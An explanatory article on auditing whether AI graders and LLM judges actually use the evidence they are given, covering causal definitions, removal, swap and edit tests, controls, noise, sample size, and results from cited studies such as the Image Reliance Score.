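# Testing whether an AI grader uses the evidence it is given

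## What a grader is given, and what it means to use it

An AI grader is a model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Some graders are general-purpose language models prompted for a verdict, which researchers call LLM judges. Others are reward models, which developers train to return a number for each answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "grader" more broadly to include human reviewers and ordinary code, such as a script that runs a program's tests. An engineer can read code to see which inputs its result depends on, but nobody can do this with a model, so the dependence needs testing.

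Every grader receives something to grade and some criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on LLM judges, adds the format of the comparison (one answer at a time, two side by side, or a list) and an optional reference. The reference can be an answer key, a photograph, a source document or the log of a test run. In an example from Anthropic, a customer-service agent handles a refund, and the grader checks the agent's reply against the refund policy that the agent looked up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a reference answer for factual tasks in particular, because the judge may lack the relevant knowledge.

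Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop rented out 40 bicycles in April, 70 in May and 55 in June. Someone asks a model which month was busiest, and it answers, "May, with 70 rentals." The grader gets the question, the chart, the model's answer, and an instruction to return "correct" or "incorrect". The answer is the *response*, and the chart is the *evidence*, the material that lets the grader check the response. If the model had also written out its working ("the May bar reaches 70 and the June bar 55"), that would be part of the response too, even though it describes the chart. A grader can check that such a response is consistent with itself and return a verdict without using the chart.

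A grader's verdicts can be averaged over many questions to give a benchmark score. They can also be used to filter data. *DKL* (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10, which cut one test set from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. A grader can choose the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them, which consistently improved responses in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). Verdicts also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where training pushes a model towards whatever scores well. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that this can amplify even small systematic biases in the scoring.

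Sometimes one grader has two of these roles. In *Rubricon* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored a model's answers to health questions during training, then graded the finished model on held-out questions. Experts wrote the rubrics for the second round, which helps, but a blind spot in the grader could still shape the trained model and then go undetected when the same grader evaluated it.

A grader that ignores its evidence is no better placed than one that never received it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured the effect of missing evidence by having a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to conform to. After revising, the system performed worse than it had at the start on both instruction following and question answering.

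### Use as cause and effect

A grader *uses* a piece of evidence if changing the relevant content of that evidence, and nothing else, would change its verdict. In the bicycle case, if the June bar is redrawn at 90 and the question, instruction and response stay the same, the answer "May, with 70 rentals" becomes wrong. A grader that uses the chart will then switch from "correct" to "incorrect".

Let J(x, r) be the verdict on response r given evidence x. The question is whether J(x, r) and J(x′, r) differ when x′ has different relevant content. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) defines the use of images this way, as the causal effect of the image on the verdict with the text held fixed, and bases a "verdict grounding score" on this definition. Causal claims are often hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise,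 but here an auditor can make the second chart, run the grader again, and compare the verdicts.

The definition says "relevant" because some changes to the evidence don't affect which verdict is right. Coloring the chart's bars green is one such change. A grader that reverses its verdict after that change is unstable, and the reversal doesn't show that it read the numbers. A grader may also use the evidence only some of the time, for example by following the chart in sixty cases out of a hundred and going by the wording of the response in the rest.

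A grader's comments on the evidence only weakly support the claim that its verdict depends on that evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) looked at judges that had given one-sided verdicts on claims with evidence on both sides. When required to list the supporting and opposing items before ruling, most of the judges listed the opposing items in the majority of these cases, then ruled against them in the same exchange. Two open-weight judges did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A grader's mention of a chart is even weaker support when the response being graded has already quoted the chart's figures.

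### Needed, used, right

People who ask whether a grader "really looks at" its evidence may be asking whether the evidence was needed, whether the grader used it, or whether the verdict was right. In practice, these questions sometimes have different answers.

Evidence is needed when the grader could not reliably reach the right verdict without it. Nobody can check the response "May, with 70 rentals" without the chart. But a grader could reject "June was busiest, with 55 rentals against 70 in May" without the chart, because that response contradicts itself. Whether evidence is needed also depends on the grader, since a model may have learned the same information in training.

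*ProofPatch* (2026) describes a case where a grader had little need for the evidence it was given. An LLM judge had to decide whether mathematical statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, were faithful to their informal originals. It was right on 84.5% of them without evidence from Lean's own checker, and on 84.0% with that evidence added to the prompt. Without the evidence, it had already objected to 40 of the 47 statements that the checker refuted or found contradictory. The two accuracy figures don't show whether the judge used the added evidence, because it may have relied on it heavily and arrived at the same verdicts.

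A grader can also reach a wrong verdict because it relied on its evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses the numbered documents that set internet standards, in which a newer document often replaces an older one. Each faulty answer cited a document whose replacement had already come out. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in some runs, a line from a record of replacements. When that line was correct, judges caught nearly every fault. The researchers then deleted half the links from the record, so that for 24 of the faults the line wrongly listed the old document as still in force.

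| Judge | Faults caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

By the causal definition, these judges used the record, because changing only its line changed the verdict. But the record displaced the other evidence they were given, which most of them could read well enough when the record was absent. A test that checked only whether the verdict depended on the record would have passed them.

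### Why accuracy does not answer the question

People usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels and reporting how often the two agree. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of answers about charts, with one correct answer in each pair, and in 80 pairs the correct answer is also the more fluent one. A grader that always picks the more fluent answer scores 80%. It would score the same if the charts were blank or came from a different set of questions.

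A grader that reads every chart perfectly but always picks the wrong answer has zero accuracy, even though its verdict depends entirely on the evidence. Such a grader is unlikely in practice, though a reversed label in the code would produce one. Accuracy and dependence on the evidence are therefore separate quantities.

| Grader | Accuracy on the 100 pairs | Verdicts that change when an edit to the chart reverses the right choice |
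|---|---|---|
| Reads the chart, picks the answer it supports | 100% | 100% |
| Reads the chart, picks the other answer | 0% | 100% |
| Ignores the chart, picks the more fluent answer | 80% | 0% |
| Ignores the chart, picks the less fluent answer | 20% | 0% |

Khanbayov and Kurban prove the general version: no leaderboard score, however high, guarantees any minimum use of the image. For any accuracy, such as 93%, there can be a rule that depends only on the text and agrees with the labels on that share of the cases. Used as a grader, this rule has 93% accuracy, but its verdict never changes with the image.

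If a grader's accuracy is 80% with its evidence and 65% without it, at least 15% of its verdicts must have changed. But equal accuracies don't show that the verdicts stayed the same, because changes for the better and for the worse can cancel out.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether the evidence is needed, unless someone reports a blind grader's score on the same cases. It measures how often verdicts are right only for the mix of cases in the set. If we rebalance the 100 pairs so that the fluent answer is correct in half of them, the fluency grader's accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, even though the grader hasn't changed.

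In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They had GPT-4o mark, from the text alone, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning it had more detail and explanation. In one widely used benchmark, people had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. Judges scored above 65% on that mix. When the researchers balanced the pairs so that people had preferred the more informative answer in only half of them, accuracy fell to around 55%, slightly better than chance.

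GPT-4o's overall accuracy as a judge was 66.5%, which hides a 59-point gap between the two kinds of pair. Together, these figures imply that it was right about 85% of the time when the more informative answer was the preferred one, and about 26% of the time when it was not. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The drop does not prove that the judges ignored the images, since a judge could register the image and still give more weight to detail. But the errors often did not come from an inability to read the image. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it often answered correctly, and then as a judge it chose the answer that contradicted its own.

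### Earlier tests that withheld the input

Researchers met this problem in question-answering models years before they used language models as graders. In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it. *VQA* (2015), which introduced a large dataset for the task, also trained models on the questions alone. The best of these scored 50.4%, compared with 57.8% for the best model that received the image. People scored 40.8% without the image and 83.3% with it. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) reported a similar result on a smaller dataset, where the question-only model scored 17.2% and the best model with vision scored 19.4%. In both papers, the best question-only model beat people who could not see the image by more than nine points.

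A model can beat people at blind guessing by learning patterns in a dataset. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) identified some of these patterns. For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" scored 87%, because the question writers could see the image and rarely asked about something like a clock tower unless there was one. To counter this, they found a second, similar image with a different answer for each question. On the paired images, the best existing model's score fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

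Language inference had the same problem. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise. It labelled about 67% of one large dataset, SNLI, correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested the same approach on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. When asked for a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "sleeping", or "cat" because so many of the premises described pictures of dogs. *Hypothesis-only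 Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that datasets written by language models also contain such clues.

The success of a baseline trained without the premise shows that the premise was often not needed, but it doesn't show that a model trained with the premise ignores it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. They took cases that a simple baseline had got right, rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, and ran a model trained on full inputs (RoBERTa). For most types of label change, the model gave the new label at least three-quarters of the time. The exception was the change from "open" to "implied", where it gave the new label 42% of the time.

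In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automated the check by replacing the premise with one from an unrelated example and counting how often the prediction changed. They objected to deleting the premise instead, because a model trained on pairs may behave oddly when half the pair is missing, and an auditor cannot distinguish that odd behavior from attention to the premise. As they gave GPT-3 more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but its attentiveness to the swapped part fell.

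The tests for graders apply these ideas to the verdict instead of the answer. A removal test deletes or blanks the evidence and grades the same response again. A swap test replaces the evidence with evidence from another case or with different content. An edit test makes a small change that reverses which verdict is correct, and compares its effect with that of a change that leaves the correct verdict the same. Attribution divides the credit for a verdict among the parts of the input, so an auditor can see how much is due to the evidence.

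## Setting up the test: cases, expected verdicts, controls and sample size

The main result of a removal, swap or edit test is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the verdict changes between the two versions of the evidence. A flip rate of 10% could come from a grader that rarely uses its evidence. It could also come from cases that never needed the evidence, from edits that failed, or from a grader that changes one verdict in ten when it sees the same input twice. The flip rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so an auditor has to prepare for them before the run.

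### Choosing cases that need the evidence

In a good case, a *blind grader*, whose verdict does not depend on the evidence, could only guess. Benchmarks differ widely in how many such cases they contain. In *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, an anonymous conference submission, a text-only model (Qwen3-8B) scored 46.2% on MMMU, a set of expert-level questions about images. It scored 21% on MMMU-Pro Vision, a version meant to prevent models from answering without the image, and 1% on ChartQA, which asks about charts. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a similar spread across ten domains, with the image adding about 1 point of accuracy in one domain and 77 in another.

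Stronger models can make the problem worse because they know more. *MIRAGE* (2026) compared frontier models' scores on benchmarks with and without images. For every pairing of model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. For example, a model might score 40% without images and 70% with them, a gain of 30 points. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a model that can answer a question without the image can usually grade an answer without it too.

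Cases tend to fail for one of three reasons. The simplest is that the answer is common knowledge. Khanbayov and Kurban built cases from a US map with one state highlighted, and planted a wrong capital in the response. In their first version, the response also named the state, so it might say that the highlighted state was Wyoming and its capital Denver. Graders that never saw the map caught nearly every error, because they could check the capital from the state's name.

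The wording can also give the answer away. Khanbayov and Kurban first removed the state's name from the response, but the question still contained it. When they removed it from the question too, a grader could still reject the planted capital simply because it was almost never among the four answer options. They then planted only capitals from those options. Graders without the map now caught between 36% and 64% of the errors, which is close to chance, but only 22 of the 48 cases remained.

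Finally, the evidence may contain the same fact more than once, so that deleting one copy changes little. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, blacked out the pixels of an object, such as a baseball glove, in photographs and asked seven open-weight models whether the object was there. Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of "yes" answers fell only from 96% to 90%, because the object's outline and surroundings still pointed to the answer. When they blacked out a whole box around the object, the rate fell to 74%. A document can be redundant in the same way, for example if a refund policy states its 30-day limit in both the summary and a table.

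The first check on a set of cases is a text-only run, in which the grader isn't given the chart. For each case, the auditor writes two responses that differ only in the claim that the chart is needed to check, such as "May, with 70 rentals" and "June, with 70 rentals". The grader then has no basis for preferring either, so it should pick the right one about half the time over the whole set. The auditor should run this check on both the grader under test and a strong model that may know more.

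Deleting every case that the grader gets right in a single blind run would throw out half of the good cases, because a guess between two responses is right half the time. Five blind runs per case are better, since a grader guessing at random gets all five right only 3% of the time. Even then, a grader with a fixed lean, say towards the later month, will be right every time on some good cases, so the score for the whole set matters more than the record on any single case.

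In the second check, people should judge the cases both with and without the evidence. A case is bad if people can judge it without the evidence. Even when people need the evidence, a model might be able to judge the case without it, as the question-only models in *VQA* showed.

People who see the evidence can catch wrong labels. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four sets of questions and answers about the same 540 images. Six open-weight models passed the text-only check because their accuracy fell to between 1% and 9% without the images. But human reviewers corrected 12% to 22% of the generated answers in three of the sets, and 43% in the set Gemini wrote from the images alone. That set was also the hardest to answer from text, so the cases that most need the evidence may have the least reliable labels.

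### Writing down the expected verdicts

Before the run, the auditor writes down what a good grader should do under each change. For the bicycle chart, where May has 70 rentals and June has 55, the list might look like this:

| Change to the chart | Expected verdict on "May, with 70 rentals" |
|---|---|
| None | Correct |
| June bar raised to 90 | Incorrect |
| Bars colored green | Correct |
| Chart from another year, with June highest | Incorrect |
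| Chart of rainfall | Depends on the rule for missing evidence |
| Blank image | Depends on the rule for missing evidence |

The list has to give the direction of each expected change, because a grader can change its verdict the wrong way. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs harmful examples with slightly edited benign ones, and reports both the share of pairs where the two predictions differ and the share where both are right. If the predictions differ in 60 pairs out of 100 and both are right in 45, then the model got 15 pairs backwards, and a flip rate of 60% would count those 15 as successes.

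Cases without a clear expected verdict should be excluded. *VisualFLIP* (2026), a test of whether models' answers depend on critical details of an image, uses a model to plan the edits. It instructs the model to avoid edits that leave the new answer ambiguous, and to reject a case if no small edit would reverse the answer.

A written prediction also needs to specify what would count as success. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, preregistered a prediction that compared the judges' accuracy with how closely two trained human raters agreed, but didn't specify on how many of the four essay sets the judges had to do better. The best judge did better on one. The researchers disclosed both readings of the prediction and counted it as unsupported. Stating the required number of sets in the plan would have avoided the ambiguity.

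Khanbayov and Kurban worked out their theory after seeing the pattern it explained, so they tested it on a new judge. Before sending the first query, they wrote down which of two scores would be higher on each of four datasets and committed to reporting every result. The prediction held on all four.

### What should happen when the evidence is missing?

Suppose the chart is blank and the response is "May, with 70 rentals." People disagree about what a good grader should do. Some think it should lower the score, since nothing supports the claim. This makes sense for a grader that supplies training rewards, because rewarding unsupported claims teaches a model to make more of them.

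Another view is that the grader should return "cannot tell", since nothing contradicts the claim either. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a grader without the decisive evidence has to rely on its prior beliefs, and may then penalize valid answers it doesn't know about. Its preferred solution is for the grader to find the evidence before deciding.

The grader could instead grade what remains. For a response that contradicts itself, such as "June was busiest, with 55 rentals against 70 in May", "cannot tell" would be too cautious. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested models on clinical decisions with information missing, only some of which could still be decided. The models judged too early more often than they held back unnecessarily, but they did both. Models and prompts with fewer errors of one kind tended to have more of the other.

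A grader may also reach the correct verdict from memory, without using the evidence. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which includes a condition that withholds the evidence, does not count a definite verdict in that condition as a clear error.

Offering a "cannot tell" option may not be enough. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to their yes-or-no questions, then removed or degraded the images. The models were answering questions, not grading answers, so the result only suggests how a grader might behave.

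| Model | Chose "unknown" with no image | With 75% of the image blacked out | With heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 5% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Molmo-7B | 0% | 2% | 16% |

With no image, six of the seven models never chose "unknown". On the original yes-or-no version, accuracy without images was between 50% and 57%, so the models were guessing. The two models that chose "unknown" about 80% of the time for a noisy image never chose it when the image was missing. These are fairly small open-weight models, and today's best models may do better. But the results are still a reason for an auditor to decide in advance how to remove the evidence, since deleting it and degrading it can produce opposite behavior.

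A lower score after removal is hard to interpret too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini correctly rejected 17.7% of wrong answers when it saw the real image and 58.3% when the image was blank. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose from 40.6% to 80.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from 41.1% to 31.2%. The test needs right answers as well as wrong ones, because a grader that rejects everything when the image is blank would appear to improve if it were tested only on wrong answers.

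A workable rule is to mark each case, before the run, as decidable or undecidable without the evidence. For undecidable cases, the prompt should offer "cannot tell" as a verdict, and the test plan should include a rule for counting each of the other verdicts. Swap and edit tests mostly avoid disputes over the expected verdict, because the new evidence contradicts the response.

### Controls

The first control is to run the identical input again. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, reports grading each item ten times with nine judges at temperature 0, a setting that should in principle remove randomness from a model's output. The share of items with a changed verdict ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. The researchers picked items that judges were likely to find difficult and counted an item if any of its repeats changed, so a single re-run would show fewer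 changes.

Other studies found that the noise depends on the grader. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges score the same 15 law exam answers three times at temperature 0. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five fast decision models made the same choice every time on all 50 repeated items, and the fifth did so on 96% of them.

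Instability also concentrates in certain cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict, but the median across pairs was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and one pair reached 56%. The answers in each pair were close in quality and their order was shuffled between runs, so some of the instability probably reflects sensitivity to order. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

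Yagubyan's figure is the share of runs that give the minority verdict, whereas a flip test compares two runs. If a grader gives its minority verdict 10% of the time, two runs will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An auditor should therefore measure re-run noise the same way as the flip rate, by comparing pairs of runs.

Running the grader at temperature 0 would cut some of this noise, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature for that reason alone. Temperature 0 changes the behavior under test and can turn a mild preference into an all-or-nothing verdict. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that isn't due to random variation between runs. It's better to use the temperature the grader will have in practice and repeat the runs.

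A *harmless control* changes the evidence but not the correct verdict, for example by saving the image in another format or changing a document's font. It measures the grader's sensitivity to irrelevant differences, which can change verdicts more often than repeating an identical run does. In *Jagged Judges*, adding a random 64-character string to the prompt raised Claude 4.6 Sonnet's rate of changed verdicts from 2.1% to 5.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 5.3% to 9.9%.

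Editing tools also leave marks, such as a blurred patch, and a grader might react to these instead of the new content. An *edit-artifact control* uses the same tool on a part of the evidence that doesn't matter, such as the chart's background. If the grader changes its verdict as often after that edit as after the real one, the content had no measurable effect. Khanbayov and Kurban recalculated 32 of their scores (which run from –1 to 1) with this control, and the scores moved by 0.025 on average and by at most 0.125. The control can still miss a grader that reacts to the blur only when it covers the relevant bar.

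Every test should also include some cases where the right verdict is obvious, such as a chart where one month's bar is far taller than the rest and a response that names another month as the highest. If the grader gets these wrong, the setup is probably faulty. For instance, the image may never have reached the model. An auditor can check the scoring code separately by feeding it a full set of correct verdicts, which should earn a perfect score.

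Finally, people need to check the edits. If 10% of them fail to reverse the right verdict, a perfect grader will have a flip rate of 90%. Khanbayov and Kurban dropped a whole set of photographs because reviewers accepted only 70% of the edits, below the required 95%. If reviewers check 50 edits and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

### Choosing the outcome

An auditor can record a binary verdict, a score, or the margin between two responses. A binary verdict is closest to how people use many graders, but it doesn't show how much a score changed. Suppose a grader scores responses from 1 to 10 and the pass mark is 5. If an edit lowers every score from 8.2 to 6.5, the flip rate is zero. If it lowers every score from 5.1 to 4.9, the flip rate is 100%, even though the scores barely changed.

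The first of these happened in Khanbayov and Kurban's audit. On the map questions, Llama-3.2-Vision's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edits, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold, so the binary measure showed almost no effect. Lan and colleagues saw something similar when they blacked out an object. The log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no" shrank but often stayed above zero, so the answer was still "yes". For example, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 98% to 70% would cut this margin from 3.9 to 0.8 without changing the answer.

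For reward models, which give each response a number, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, convert the gap between two rewards into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^–(r₁ – r₂))

Here r₁ is the reward for the better response and r₂ the reward for the worse one. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 0.2 gives 55%. The reward model scores the same response higher in both cases, but an edit that reduced the gap from 2 to 0.2 would have removed most of the basis for that preference.

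Forcing a judge to choose between two responses can make tiny differences look decisive. Yagubyan's judges regularly picked winners between answers whose scores, averaged over all the pairs, differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

The choice of outcome also affects how noisy the results are. *Jagged Judges* counts a change on a 1–5 scale only if the score moves at least two places. On one safety dataset, identical re-runs changed 6.4% of binary verdicts but only 1.6% of verdicts on the 1–5 scale. The auditor can easily save both the raw score and the verdict, but should name the main outcome before the run to avoid picking whichever looks better afterwards.

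### Noise and sample size

Suppose a grader changes its verdict on 10% of cases after a truth-flipping edit, meaning one that reverses the correct verdict, and on 8% of cases in identical re-runs. The edit can explain only the 2-point difference, and even that may be chance. Say there are 100 cases, and the verdict flipped only after the edit in 7, only on the re-run in 5, and both times in 3. The 95% margin on the difference is then about 7 points either way. If flips occurred in the same proportions, the auditor would need about 1,150 cases to reduce the margin to 2 points.

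For a single flip rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 – p) / n)

With a flip rate of 40% and 100 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 10 percentage points. To halve the margin, the auditor needs four times as many cases.

| Cases | Margin around a 40% flip rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | ±24 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
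| 1,000 | ±3 points |

With 16 cases, a true flip rate of 20% and one of 60% would both be consistent with the result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula's error bars tend to be too small in small samples, and they recommend other methods below a few hundred cases. For example, if none of 16 verdicts flips, the formula gives a margin of zero, but an exact calculation gives a true flip rate of up to 21%.

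*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise between repeated runs of the same case from the noise due to which cases were sampled. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the run-to-run noise, so reducing the sampling noise requires more cases. In an example from Miller where case difficulty is evenly spread, going from one run per case to four halves the total variance, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

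It also helps to pair the comparisons by running each case through both the edit and the control, so the auditor can compare the two results case by case instead of comparing two averages. According to Wang, when two models are tested on a benchmark of 164 questions, their scores have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance if each score is treated separately, 8 if the comparison is paired, and 2 to 4 if it's paired and averaged over repeated runs.

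A *paired bootstrap* is a simple way to get the margin. With 100 cases, the auditor draws 100 case numbers at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each drawn case's results under both the edit and the control. The auditor then subtracts the control's flip rate from the edit's, and repeats the process a couple of thousand times (Khanbayov and Kurban used 2,000 draws). The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. The bootstrap can't make up for a tiny sample, because if no verdict flipped in the original cases, none will flip in any of the draws.

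All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Ten questions about one chart are not, because a grader that misreads the chart may get all ten wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so the benchmark was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Resampling whole charts or documents in the bootstrap accounts for this dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

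Sharing cases between graders creates a similar problem. If nine graders all flip their verdicts on the same 100 charts, this is weaker evidence than if each had been tested on a different set, since the 100 charts may share some peculiarity.

An auditor who runs 36 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, should expect about two to look significant when there is no real effect. Holm's correction requires the strongest result to pass a threshold of 0.05/36, the next 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. In Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, this reduced the number of significant results from 26 to 23, and the three that dropped out all came from the two small datasets of 16 and 22 cases. Zang and colleagues, who tested reward models under ten kinds of change, used a version of the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.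 They also required the effect to exceed a size chosen in advance, because with enough cases even a trivial effect becomes significant.

An insignificant result doesn't show that a grader ignores its evidence, since the test may have been too small to detect an effect. To support that conclusion, the auditor has to decide beforehand what effect would be negligible, such as 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. The interval of 2 ± 7 points from the 100 cases above includes zero but extends to 9 points, so it supports neither the claim that the grader used the evidence nor the claim that it didn't.

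## Blanking or exchanging the image

An auditor runs a removal or swap test on an image grader by having it grade each case with several versions of the image, while keeping the question, response, instructions and model settings the same. For the bicycle chart, the grader sees the original chart, then a black rectangle of the same size, then no image, then an unrelated picture such as a photograph of elephants. A second run with the original chart shows how often the verdict changes even when the input stays the same.

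Each version has a different drawback. If the auditor removes the image, the instructions may still tell the grader to examine "the image", and the model may process a text-only request differently. A black image preserves the format of the request, but few graders receive one in normal use. An unrelated image looks like ordinary input but doesn't match the question. If the auditor draws it at random from the other cases, someone should check that it doesn't happen to support the response.

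A grader that scores a single response can lower its score when the auditor removes the chart, but one that compares two answers usually still has to choose between them. In that case, the auditor can only see whether the choice changes.

### The Image Reliance Score

Zou and colleagues, who found that judges tend to favor the more informative of two answers, also ran the simplest removal test, with the image and without it. They summarized the result as an *Image Reliance Score*:

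Image Reliance Score = accuracy with the image – accuracy without the image

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. The researchers used two benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge, which has 7,756 pairs, and VL-RewardBench, which has 1,247 pairs, all of which several smaller models had got wrong. They first corrected by hand the many labeling errors they found in both.

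| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: without image | With | Score | VL-RewardBench: without image | With | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | –1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
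| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | –0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

Every gain is under 5 points, and in two cells the judge did slightly better without the image. Zou and colleagues concluded that judges are "nearly blind" to images.

That conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, and removing the images has this effect:

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image | Total |
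|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Wrong with the image | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 66% to 64%, so the Image Reliance Score is 2 points. But 30 verdicts changed, 16 from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The flip rate counts all 30, whereas the score reflects only the difference between 16 and 14.

GPT-4o's accuracies on the first benchmark, 66.45% and 65.46%, are therefore compatible with any flip rate from 1% to 68%. (It would reach 68% if the judge never got the same pair wrong both times.)

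In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, GPT-5.4 mini judged 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. With a blank image, it rejected 39 more of the wrong answers and 42 more of the right ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy fell only from 52.8% to 51.1%, although at least 81 of its 180 verdicts had changed.

A high flip rate doesn't prove that a judge used the image's content, either. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) had 13 judges read 200 sentences containing phrases like "kicked the bucket" and label how literal or figurative each phrase was. Some runs added a picture of the phrase's literal or figurative meaning. The guidelines required judges to decide from the sentence alone, so the pictures should not have changed any labels.

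The judges reacted to the presence of a picture, but mostly not to what it showed. Adding a picture that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with human labels was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with an opposite one. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went in the direction of the meaning shown.

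In the 100-pair example, 16 changes one way and 14 the other is about what noise alone would produce. If a second run with the original images changes 28 verdicts, removing the images had almost no effect. If it changes only 4, the images had a large influence but hardly helped. An auditor therefore needs the full table of changes and the rerun, not just the difference in accuracy.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If 30% of verdicts changed, the 95% margin of error on the score would be about 1.2 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 3 points on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o's score of 0.99 would then be indistinguishable from zero, as would four of the six scores on VL-RewardBench.

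### When the more informative answer is wrong

Zou and colleagues have stronger evidence of a problem in the accuracy gap between pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and pairs where they preferred the less informative one, usually because the other answer contained a detail that the image contradicted or didn't support. They call this gap *informativeness bias*, and GPT-4o was not the only judge to show it on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

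| Judge | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
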